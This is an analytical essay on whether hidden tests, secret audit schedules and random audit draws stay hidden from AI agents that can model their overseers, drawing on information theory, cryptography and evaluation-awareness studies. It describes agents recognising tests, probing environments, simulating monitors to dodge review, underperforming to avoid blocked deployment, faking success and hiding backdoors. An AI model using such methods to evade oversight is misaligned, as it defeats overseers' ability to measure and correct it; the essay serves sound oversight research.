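# Whether Hiding Tests and Audits Still Works When an AI Can Model Its Overseer

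## What overseers hide from the systems they check

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system does and acting on the findings. Much of it depends on secrecy. Developers do not tell a model which of its tasks are tests, and a company that runs a software agent does not tell it which of its actions a reviewer will read. The overseer is the person, organisation or program that does the checking, and the agent is the system being checked. It helps to treat the agent as an optimizer, which picks the actions that best serve its objective, given what it believes. A violation is an action that the overseer forbids and the agent would gain from.

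The case for secrecy is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. Similarly, a system under pressure to pass a known check learns to satisfy the check, whether or not it does what the check was meant to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. Some of them require no scheming. Selecting hard on an imperfect proxy yields less of the goal than the proxy suggests, and a correlation that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. The mechanism that matters most for secrecy is the adversarial one, in which the agent manipulates the measure itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this mechanism out because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but warned that later ones might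 not be.

The amount of damage depends on the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of overoptimisation in which the gap between measure and goal has a heavy tail, meaning very large gaps are not especially rare. An agent that searches for such gaps will presumably find them sooner than one that comes across them by chance.

One remedy is to keep part of the check secret. Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, proposed this for England's National Health Service (NHS), whose hospitals the government then rated with stars. As an example of gaming, they cited the apocryphal Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. They argued for more randomness in assessment at the expense of transparency, an idea they traced to Jeremy Bentham. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed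 metrics*, listed secrecy among the defences against gaming, along with random weights and choosing the measure after the fact.

### Five things an overseer can hide

The most familiar secret is which tasks are tests. Some hospitals keep this secret when they measure how often staff clean their hands, using covert observers as well as known ones. The *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, the American infection-control guidance, notes that this method is nicknamed "secret shopper". The AI counterpart is the hidden test, a task that developers disguise as real work to observe the agent. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) describes one in which developers give the agent a software issue it cannot possibly resolve, to see whether it submits a change and falsely claims success. The result means little if the agent suspects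 a test, so the main threat to this kind of secret is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real.

An audit is a close check of real work the agent has already done, and the overseer can hide when audits happen and how often. When Bevan and Hood wrote, inspectors of English care homes had a legal duty to arrive unannounced, and few drivers know the hours at which a given speed camera is switched on. A developer that reviews a sample of an agent's logged actions can likewise hide the schedule and the rate. The agent may still guess how likely an audit is. OpenAI gives the example of a model working where data retention is sensitive, which might conclude that nobody is likely to log its actions and review them later. Hiding the date also loses a benefit, since, as Bevan and Hood concede, an organisation that knows when it will be inspected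 looks carefully at itself.

Overseers can keep what they grade secret even when everyone knows the date. Students sitting an unseen exam know the syllabus and the time but not the questions, so their safest course is to learn the whole syllabus. In the first two years of the NHS ratings, managers knew the government's priorities but did not learn how the assessors would score them until about a week before publication. The standard case in AI is a coding task with hidden tests, which run only after the agent has submitted its work. Agents now reason openly about such tests. In *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents on long tasks, one agent guessed that the hidden tests came from the published fix to the real project. It found that fix in the project's local history and applied it verbatim. Reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, instead of about the task itself, is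 called metagaming.

An overseer can also hide what the sanction will be. Employers often do this with rules that promise discipline "up to and including dismissal" without specifying the penalty. For an AI system, the sanction might be retraining, tighter restrictions or withdrawal from use, and a developer need not tell the agent which behavior leads to which sanction. There is some evidence that disclosure matters. OpenAI ran a question-and-answer test in two versions. One told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and the other that a score below the threshold would. The model's reasoning about evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. Knowing the consequence seems to help an agent plan around it. But hiding the sanction has a drawback, because a sanction can't deter an agent that doesn't know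 about it.

The last thing an overseer can hide is the draw, the random outcome that decides which actions it audits. After the 1976 US elections, the Federal Election Commission wanted to audit campaigns for the House of Representatives but could not afford to audit them all. According to The Regulatory Review's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, the commission's auditors settled on 10 percent of House seats and let a computer pick them. They did this for fairness, but it also meant that the rate and the procedure could be public while the selection remained unknown until the computer ran. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) studies the same arrangement for AI agents, assuming an agent that knows the audit rule and the audit rate and lacks only the random seed.

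An overseer can lose one of these secrets without losing the others. The Commission hid only the draw, and an examiner hides the questions but announces the date.

### Measuring behaviour and deterring violations

Overseers keep secrets either to measure how the agent behaves or to deter it from violations. To measure its typical behaviour, they must keep it from knowing that it is being observed. Deterrence requires much less secrecy, because the agent can know all about the system of checks as long as it cannot rule out being caught.

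The two purposes diverged at a Taiwanese hospital. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared 38 open observers with 93 covert ones, most of them medical students on rotation who memorised short codes and wrote them down later. It matched the observations by department, occupation, place and time, giving 3,047 pairs. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that open observers recorded and 55% of those that covert observers recorded.

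Open observation badly overstated how often staff cleaned their hands, and the error differed between groups, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Nurses had a much higher rate than physicians under open observation (84% against 68%), but not under covert observation (54% against 57%). Open observation did work as a deterrent, since staff washed their hands more when they could see someone watching. The *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* advises against using it to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care, but allows it during high-risk procedures such as inserting a central line, where the aim is to correct lapses on the spot.

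AI overseers may likewise want to deter misbehavior or to learn what a model is like. If a model behaves well only when it believes someone is monitoring it, deterrence succeeds whenever the model holds that belief. But this is close to the worst case for learning what the model is like, because the model will look good in every observation it notices. OpenAI also worries that such a model might misbehave in deployment when it wrongly concludes that nobody is watching.

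Deterrence can work without surprise. Wong, in *Surprise! When do they work best for auditors?*, studied the officials who run India's rural employment guarantee in the state of Jharkhand. Between 2016 and 2019, auditors there audited officials in random order and did not audit anyone twice before the round was complete. Officials who had waited a long time could therefore expect an audit soon, and those who had already been audited knew they were safe for a while. Spending fell by 15% where officials had strong reason to expect an audit, and did not change detectably where they thought one less likely. Wong attributes the fall to reduced misappropriation. When only a near-certain audit deters officials, an overseer does better to tell a random group that audits are coming and the rest that they are not. Wong estimates that such advance notice would have saved $35 million compared with leaving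 everyone uncertain, about 16% of the programme's annual spending in that setting. The figure comes from a model fitted to one programme, and it would change if officials responded more to small risks. Still, the study shows that deterrence depends on what the agent expects, which an overseer can shape by announcing audits as well as by keeping them secret.

Much of the disagreement about hidden oversight comes from confusing its two purposes, measuring how models behave and deterring misbehaviour. Evidence that models recognise tests casts doubt on hidden tests as a way of measuring them, but it does not show that a model which expects occasional audits of its real work will ignore those audits. Evidence that audits deter misbehaviour also reveals little about how a system would act if it were sure no one was checking.

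Random audits can both deter violations and measure how often they happen. An agent that knows the audit rate but not which actions will be audited may behave better because of the audits, and the audited actions are still a fair sample of its behavior under that rate. Zhu and colleagues point out that keeping the selection secret helps catch cheating and is also necessary for the overseer's estimate of the violation rate to be correct.

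### An agent with a thousand tasks

A small example makes these differences concrete. An agent carries out 1,000 tasks. Its overseer can afford 50 audits and picks the tasks at random, so the audit rate, the probability *p* that the overseer audits a given task, is 50/1,000 = 0.05. Audits are imperfect. The detection probability *d*, which is the chance that an audit of a violation finds it, is 0.8. If the agent knows *p* and *d* but not the draw, a single violation carries a risk of

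*p* × *d* = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04,

or one chance in 25 that the overseer catches it. Whether a risk of this size is enough to deter depends on the sanction and on what the violation is worth to the agent.

Suppose the agent commits violations on 100 of the tasks without regard to the audits. On average, five of these fall among the audited tasks and the overseer finds four. Dividing four by 0.04 gives the true number, 100. If the agent instead learns which tasks will be audited before it acts, it can confine its violations to the other 950. The overseer then finds none and estimates a violation rate of zero, however many there were, so the audits neither deter violations nor measure them.

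Leaks can also be partial. Suppose the overseer draws all 50 audits from the 200 tasks that involve payments, and the agent works this out. The agent still doesn't know which payment tasks will be audited, but the audit rate on them is now 50/200 = 0.25. Its risk of being caught on a payment task is 0.2, five times what it was, and it faces no risk on the other 800 tasks.

### The question

As an agent gets better at modelling its overseer, does its uncertainty about each hidden item go to zero, and if not, which items stay hidden and why? Modelling the overseer here means predicting its choices from whatever the agent has seen, such as its training, its stream of tasks and anything written about how the overseer works. The agent's uncertainty about an item goes to zero when the probability it assigns to the truth approaches 1. The question must be asked separately for each item, because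 the agent in the example might know that *p* is exactly 0.05 and still have no idea whether task 612 is one of the 50.

The intuitive argument that an AI could work out what its overseers hide starts with the overseers' habits. Their budgets, favourite subjects and house style all leave traces, which ordinary people can already read. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* describes hospital auditors' complaints that staff soon recognise them and tell colleagues. Student observers went unrecognised for about the first month. Manheim similarly says that secret measures tend to become less effective as people collect their rewards and infer what earned them. A capable AI system might need fewer clues. Models also seem to be reasoning more about oversight. OpenAI saw metagaming increase while it trained its o3 model for capabilities, and *Measuring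 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a rise across successive versions within a model lineage. But OpenAI notes that a model can correctly identify an alignment test and still be wrong about which answer earns the reward. Those who accept the argument expect such mistakes to become rarer as models improve.

Intuitively, some secrets are safe even from an AI that models its overseer well, because they don't depend on the overseer's habits. The intuition is strongest when a random device chooses what to audit, since knowing the overseer doesn't help predict the draw. A campaign treasurer who knew every habit of the Federal Election Commission's auditors could still have put the chance of an audit for any one House seat at no better than one in ten. Something similar might hold for a test that copies a piece of real work so closely that the AI can't notice any difference,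 if anyone can build one.

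## How much an agent can infer from the evidence it sees

However well an agent models its overseer, it can only infer a hidden fact, *S*, from the evidence it has, *E*. *S* might be whether the current task is a test, or whether task 612 is among the 50 that the overseer will audit. *E* includes the task itself, the agent's instructions, what it learned in training and what it remembers of earlier tasks. The agent can't add to this evidence by thinking longer, so there is an information-theoretic limit on how good its guesses about *S* can become.

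### Thinking cannot add evidence

The mutual information between *S* and *E* is the average amount by which seeing *E* reduces uncertainty about *S*. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are tests. If every test carries a label and no real task does, the label removes all uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the label appears equally often in tests and real tasks, the mutual information is 0. Real cues usually lie in between. If invented-sounding names appear in 55% of the steps of a test and 45% of the steps of real work, one step gives the agent about 0.007 bits about whether it is in a test.

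By the data-processing inequality, nothing an agent computes from *E* can have more mutual information with *S* than *E* does. Similarly, sharpening a blurred photograph may make a number plate easier to read, but it can't recover digits the blur erased. The inequality requires that the agent's conclusions depend on *S* only through *E*. This is true of anything the agent works out by thinking, because thinking is computation on *E*, perhaps with random choices unrelated to *S*.

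*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the inequality to AI tests. *S* is whether the agent is under evaluation or in deployment, and *E* is its full interaction history. The agent's action depends on *S* only through that history, so the action can't carry more information about *S* than the history does. Santos-Grueiro assumes an agent that exploits every available clue, so the result doesn't rely on the agent being weak.

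### The best guess from one look

How often can an agent be right about whether a task is a test? Assume again that half of its tasks are tests and that it gets one observation. Let *T* be the probability distribution of that observation in tests and *R* its distribution in real work. A way of guessing amounts to a set *A* of observations to which the agent answers "test". On a test it is right with probability *T*(*A*), and on real work with probability 1 − *R*(*A*). Its overall accuracy is

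½*T*(*A*) + ½(1 − *R*(*A*)) = ½ + ½(*T*(*A*) − *R*(*A*)).

The agent does best by making *T*(*A*) − *R*(*A*) as large as it can, which means answering "test" whenever the observation is likelier in a test than in real work. The largest value that this difference can take is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore

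(1 + TV)/2.

For the invented-sounding names, TV is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the ceiling on accuracy is 55%. An agent that overlooks half of these names is right 52.5% of the time. A more observant agent gets closer to 55%, but no agent, however capable, can exceed that from a single step. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the matching result for errors, showing that even the best guesser is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. There, the guesser is an evaluator trying to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, but the same mathematics applies to any guesser.

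Accuracy can be misleading when tests and real tasks aren't equally common. If only 5% of tasks are tests, an agent that always answers "real" is right 95% of the time even though it has learned nothing. A single invented-sounding name in a task should raise the agent's estimate of the probability of a test only from 5% to about 6%. An agent can also suspect a test without having any information that distinguishes it from a real task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that if tests and real tasks come from the same distribution, a task that makes a model suspect a test will do so about as often in deployment.

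TV also limits how differently an agent can behave in tests and in real work. If TV is 0.10, an agent that acts on one look at the task and commits violations in 30% of real tasks must also commit them in at least 20% of tests, however much it wants to look good there. Imperfect tests can therefore still tell us something about the agent's behavior in real work if the leak is small.

Santos-Grueiro expresses this limit in terms of mutual information. The TV between the agent's actions in tests and in deployment is at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information between *S* and *E* in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For a single step with the names, the formula gives 0.10, almost exactly the true value. But it assumes that tests and deployment are equally likely, as Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. When only 5% of tasks are tests, there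 is little uncertainty to remove, so mutual information is low even if the agent recognises every test. The formula would then cap TV at 0.63 when it is really 1, and an overseer that relied on low mutual information would badly underestimate how much the agent's behaviour could differ between tests and deployment.

Measuring how much information leaks is hard. Santos-Grueiro considers mutual information generally intractable for long histories. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates total variation distance (TV) by sorting tasks into predefined categories and comparing how often each category occurs in evaluation and in deployment. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can only err by being too low. For example, if coding, email and payments make up the same shares of tasks in both settings, the estimate is zero, even if every customer in the tests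 has an invented name.

### What raises the ceiling

An agent usually sees more than one piece of evidence. Suppose its task has 100 independent steps, either all test steps or all real. A test then contains about 55 invented-sounding names, give or take 5, and real work about 45. The agent does best by guessing "test" if such names appear in more than half of the steps, and it is right about 84% of the time. With 400 steps, the expected counts are 220 and 180, give or take 10, and it is right about 98% of the time. Accuracy improves because the difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the scatter grows only with its square root. A cue half as strong therefore needs about four times as many steps for the same accuracy.

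*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version while studying whether an evaluator can tell that someone has tampered with a deployed model. If the average TV per sample is ε, roughly 1/ε² independent samples are enough to detect the difference reliably, but no number is enough when ε is zero. For the invented-sounding names, 1/ε² is 100, which fits the figures above.

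Evidence from cues with the same TV can accumulate at very different speeds. An error message that appears in 10% of test steps and never in real work also has a TV of 0.10, but seeing it once is enough for the agent to know it is in a test.

| Independent steps | Best accuracy, names (55% of test steps, 45% of real steps) | Best accuracy, error message (10% of test steps, 0% of real steps) |
|---|---|---|
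| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 83% |
| 100 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 400 | 98% | almost 100% |

Evidence from a cue with a total variation distance (TV) of 0.10 per step can't accumulate faster than evidence from the error message, which reaches a limit that Srivastava proves for independent samples. A stray artefact of the test environment is therefore worse for the overseer than a mild difference in style, even if both reveal equally little in any one step.

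Long episodes also make the starting odds matter less, so making tests rare helps hide them in short tasks but not in long ones. An agent that starts with a 5% probability of a test should raise that to about 28% after seeing 55 invented-sounding names in 100 steps. After seeing 220 in 400 steps, it should be more than 99% sure that it is being tested.

All of these figures assume that steps are independent, which real steps seldom are. If a developer picks one customer name at the start and uses it throughout, the agent learns no more from 100 steps than from the first, and its accuracy stays at 55%. Even if the correlation between any two steps in an episode is only 0.1, 100 steps provide about as much information as nine independent ones. An agent that counts names then reaches about 62% accuracy, and lengthening the episode hardly helps.

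Dependence between steps can also help the agent. Suppose a cue appears in half of all steps, in both tests and real work, so the agent can't tell them apart from a single step. If successive steps always match in tests but match only by chance in real work, the agent can distinguish the two with 75% accuracy after seeing two steps. An overseer that compares tests with real work one step at a time would miss this difference.

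Memory gives an agent evidence from outside the current episode. If an overseer uses one template for tests and another for real work, an agent that sees only the current task can't know which template is which, so its ceiling is 50%. If it remembers earlier tasks and their outcomes, such as scores, it may learn which template belongs to tests, and the ceiling becomes 100%. Training can have the same effect without any record of past tasks, since it stores regularities in the model's weights. Copies of an agent can also pool their evidence. Ten copies that each see 40 independent steps of the same test and share what they saw have as much evidence as one copy that sees 400.

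An overseer can take some of this evidence away by making the agent forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors and is designed to delete what it knew about unsuitable patients. Deleting the records of past tasks could likewise keep an agent from comparing them, but it would not remove regularities that training has already put into the weights.

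Finally, an agent can go looking for evidence. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluations need to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Such a system has a reason to probe. It might request a web page, or check whether a project's files have a plausible history. Each possible probe has its own TV, and the agent can choose the one with the largest, though the overseer may notice the probe. If the real environment has a working internet connection and the test environment doesn't, an agent can tell which one it is in from a single request, while an agent that only read its instructions might never find out.

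Probing helps an agent more when a test's flaws follow a pattern. Srivastava describes a case with no pattern, in which an evaluator searches a model for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, and a random function has made each input a trigger with probability ε. The chance of finding a trigger in *m* queries is at most *m* × ε, even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. By the same reasoning, if an overseer scattered a test's flaws at random over 1 in 1,000 of the places an agent might look, 50 looks would find a flaw at most 5% of the time. Real test environments are probably less favourable to the overseer, because their flaws are likely to cluster where realism is hard to achieve, and a capable agent could guess where that is.

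### Missing information and hard computation

How much ability helps depends on how the evidence relates to the secret. Sometimes *E* determines *S*, and the agent only has to notice. For example, the coding agent in *SCARCE* found the published fix in the project's own history. A weaker agent might have overlooked the history or failed to see how to use it. With secrets like this one, the agent's uncertainty approaches zero as it becomes more able.

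Mutual information doesn't capture this kind of improvement, because it describes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that does, called usable information. It is the amount by which seeing *E* improves an observer's predictions of *S* when the observer can choose only from a given set of prediction methods. If the set contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If the set is narrower, computation can create usable information. For example, a neural network can turn an image's pixels into features from which a very simple classifier can tell what the image shows. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which still limits what even an observer with unlimited computing power could get from the pixels.

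In the opposite case, the evidence is independent of the secret. Xu and colleagues show that usable information is then zero for every observer. For example, the overseer might choose which tasks to audit by a physical random draw after the agent has acted. However long the agent thinks about task 612, its probability of an audit there stays at 0.05. Cryptographers call the equivalent property of a cipher perfect secrecy. It holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but the key must be as long as the message and can be used only once.

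*E* can also contain *S* in a form that nobody can feasibly extract. Most modern cryptography relies on this. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) introduced a way to make the idea exact. An adversary picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary is right only negligibly more than half the time. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and its edge over chance is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. Someone with unlimited computing power could still work out the message. Goldwasser and Micali proved that extracting any information about it is hard on average for an efficient adversary if a certain problem in number theory is intractable.

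This works only if the encryption is randomized. If it followed a fixed public rule, the adversary could encrypt both messages itself and see which result matched the ciphertext it was given.

An overseer can get similar protection from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Suppose the overseer uses a 256-bit seed to choose 50 audits in every batch of 1,000 tasks. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 tasks from 1,000 but only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so an agent that learned which tasks the overseer audited in the first batch would almost certainly have enough evidence to identify the seed and predict every later audit. But if it had to try the seeds one by one, at a billion billion per second, it would need more than 10⁵¹ years. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats pseudorandom output as unpredictable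 to an observer with limited computing power, although one with unlimited computing power could reproduce it from the seed.

More observations don't help here the way they did with the names. If an efficient agent's advantage from one observation is negligible, its advantage from a million is at most about a million times as large, which is still negligible if the key is long enough.

The protection lasts only as long as the hardness assumption holds. Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem. Trying every seed is infeasible, but an AI might discover a shortcut, which would expose every secret that relied on the same assumption. A random draw doesn't have this weakness if the agent has no evidence about it.

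Hardness also can't hide everything an overseer wants to hide. The overseer can keep a seed secret, but the agent has to read a test to do it, so it can see anything in the text that makes the test look artificial. An agent might even use hardness against its overseer. Srivastava shows, under a similar assumption, that a deployed model could contain unsafe behaviour that someone with a secret key could activate but no efficient evaluator without the key could detect.

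### Simulating the overseer

An agent has less to infer if it can run a copy of its overseer. Suppose the overseer is a program that reviews every payment above $10,000 and every tenth change to the code. An agent with a copy can check whether an action would be reviewed before taking it, and then split the payment or wait for the next change. If the overseer is an AI monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input, an agent with a copy can try versions of its work until one passes.

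*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a simulated copy of an agent reveals. In its setting, Bob sends a robot to play a game for him, and Alice can pay to simulate the robot beforehand. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot uses a random number generator to play each move a third of the time. If Alice can predict the generator, she learns the robot's exact move and wins every time. If she can't, she learns only that the three moves are equally likely, which gives her no advantage.

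If an overseer takes the robot's place and chooses which tasks to audit by a fixed rule, an agent that can run the rule can predict those choices. If the overseer uses a physical random draw instead, the agent can learn the audit rate by simulating the overseer, but not which tasks it will pick.

The timing of a random draw also matters, because an agent may be able to find the result of a draw made before it acts. Kovařík and colleagues consider a Bob who chooses at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Alice simulates the robot he has chosen, so she learns its move even if she couldn't have predicted his choice. Likewise, if an overseer draws a month's audits on the first day and stores the list in its auditing program, an agent that can copy the program can read the list. If the overseer draws only after the agent has acted, there is no list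 for the agent to find beforehand, though the overseer must still keep the draw secure.

Human overseers are harder to copy. An agent has to build its simulation of a person from evidence such as past decisions and written guidelines, and by the data-processing inequality, the simulation can't contain more information about the person than that evidence does. The simulation may be very accurate where the person is consistent. If the person decides by rolling dice, the simulation will predict that they roll the dice but not what the result will be.

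### Whether the gap has to close

As an agent gets better at modelling its overseer, its guesses about what the overseer hides get closer to the best guesses its evidence allows. Even those best guesses may be no better than chance. For example, if the overseer makes a random draw and the agent has no evidence about the result, the agent can't learn the result by modelling the overseer better.

The expectation that secrets will leak is more plausible for secrets that stay the same. An audit rate, a grading rule and a policy on sanctions each apply to many episodes, so evidence about them can accumulate, as it did over the 400 steps. If the overseer decides on each audit by an independent draw, an agent that learns of 50 audits in 1,000 tasks can estimate the rate at 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. For the next task, it still knows only that the probability of an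 audit is about 5%, because each draw is a new secret. Hidden tests involve both kinds of secret. Whether a given task is a test is a new secret each time, but the overseer tends to write tests in similar ways.

Those who expect concealment to fail can reply that *E* won't stay fixed either. More capable agents tend to get longer tasks, better memory and more tools, all of which give them more evidence, so the ceiling on what they can infer may rise with their ability. This seems right for tests, because small differences from real work are hard to avoid and even a weak cue can reveal a test after a few hundred steps. Extra evidence is much less of a threat to a random draw, because it helps the agent only if some of it depends on the draw.

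## Whether tests can be made to look like real work

The total variation distance (TV) between tests and real work limits how well an agent can tell them apart, but nobody can calculate it for tasks as varied as those AI systems receive. Researchers can instead have a model guess which tasks are tests and count how often it is right. This gives a lower bound on TV, because a better guesser might do better.

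### Model size and recognition

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness inside 15 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, a direction in the space of a model's internal activations, which can be read without asking the model whether a prompt is a test. They found the direction by running test and deployment versions of 203 synthetic prompts through the model and taking the difference between the average activations for each version. They then scored 400 other prompts by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction, and checked whether the scores separated test prompts from ordinary ones.

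Chaudhary and colleagues measured how well the probe separated test prompts from ordinary prompts using AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt of each kind in the right order. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For each model, they recorded how far the score was from 0.5 at the layer with the strongest result. This distance grew with model size along a power law, so each doubling of size multiplied it by the same factor. They conclude that researchers can forecast the evaluation awareness of larger models.

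Such forecasts are doubtful for several reasons. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the distance can't exceed 0.5 and the power law can't hold indefinitely. Picking the best layer probably favours large models, which have more layers to pick from. The signal also depends on formatting, and was much weaker in one 20-billion-parameter model when the researchers replaced its default chat template. They also left out the Qwen family, in which awareness did not rise with size, citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training.

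*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) returned Qwen to the comparison, which covered 11 models from three families. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts, although their training data may still have included a good deal about AI testing in general.

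Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, and the accuracy of the answers did not correspond to the strength of the probe signal. The smallest Gemma model was the most accurate, with 77% of its answers correct. The smallest Llama model had the strongest probe signal (0.873), but only 51% of its usable answers were correct. A model can apparently contain information about its situation that it can't report. Probes don't measure whether it can act on that information.

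*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four of the models beat chance at classifying chat transcripts as tests or real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work. A tenfold increase in model size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family.

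Much of this skill came from recognizing exam format. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of prompts in which some tests are worded casually and some real requests are laid out like benchmark questions. The best AUROC on these prompts was 0.622. One Gemma model's AUROC dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

An overseer has more control over the format of its tests than over what the model registers internally. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of prompts, the same Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the original wording still separated tests from real use with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The model still held the information needed to tell them apart, and further training might teach it to use that information.

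Across the models, only one of the 15 pairwise correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness, covering probes, answers and behaviour, was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their behaviour less when someone reworded a harmful request, for instance by calling it hypothetical. A trend in one measure therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

The trend is clearer among the much larger models that developers now sell. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic, which runs its Claude models through automated audit scenarios and reads their internal states with interpretability tools. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43%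 of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI also reports, in a system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence suggests that newer commercial models recognise tests more often than older ones. This may have more to do with training than with size, and the evidence doesn't support a law relating recognition to parameter count.

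### Replaying real conversations

If models recognise tests by their artificial features, a developer can build tests from real conversations instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version of this method, called deployment simulation. The developer samples conversations that users had with an older model and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the rate it finds is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the developer runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

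Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise these replays. They collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real ChatGPT traffic, replayed traffic and six groups of traditional tests. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and classified it as real use or a test. A separate monitor searched the original copy's reasoning for metagaming.

| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Classified as a test | Metagaming in its reasoning |
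|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public mathematics test) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

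The detector recognised almost every traditional test, including private ones that the model is unlikely to have seen. Its reasoning pointed to obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it wrongly flagged real traffic, the user was usually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The table also shows that models often don't mention that a task is a test, even when they could recognise it as one. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the mathematics problems as tests when asked, but it reasoned about grading or oversight in fewer than 2% of them.

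These rates put the total variation distance (TV) between traditional tests and real traffic at 0.93 or more, so an agent that received equal numbers of both could classify about 97% of them correctly. For replayed traffic, the same detector gives a TV of only 0.0026, or an accuracy of 50.1%. A model that used this detector and received only one kind of traffic would need roughly 1/0.0026², or about 150,000, independent conversations to identify which kind reliably.

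That improvement is large, but the experiment was easy in two ways. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier replies come from an older one, and the new model might notice that it would have written them differently. The detector was also no more capable than the model whose transcripts it read, and a later model might find cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

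Realism matters only if the forecasts are accurate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production figures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Replays would also have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

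The forecast for the same fault in GPT-5.4 was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns compared with an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between the replay and production systems, which they consider fixable. Averaged over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

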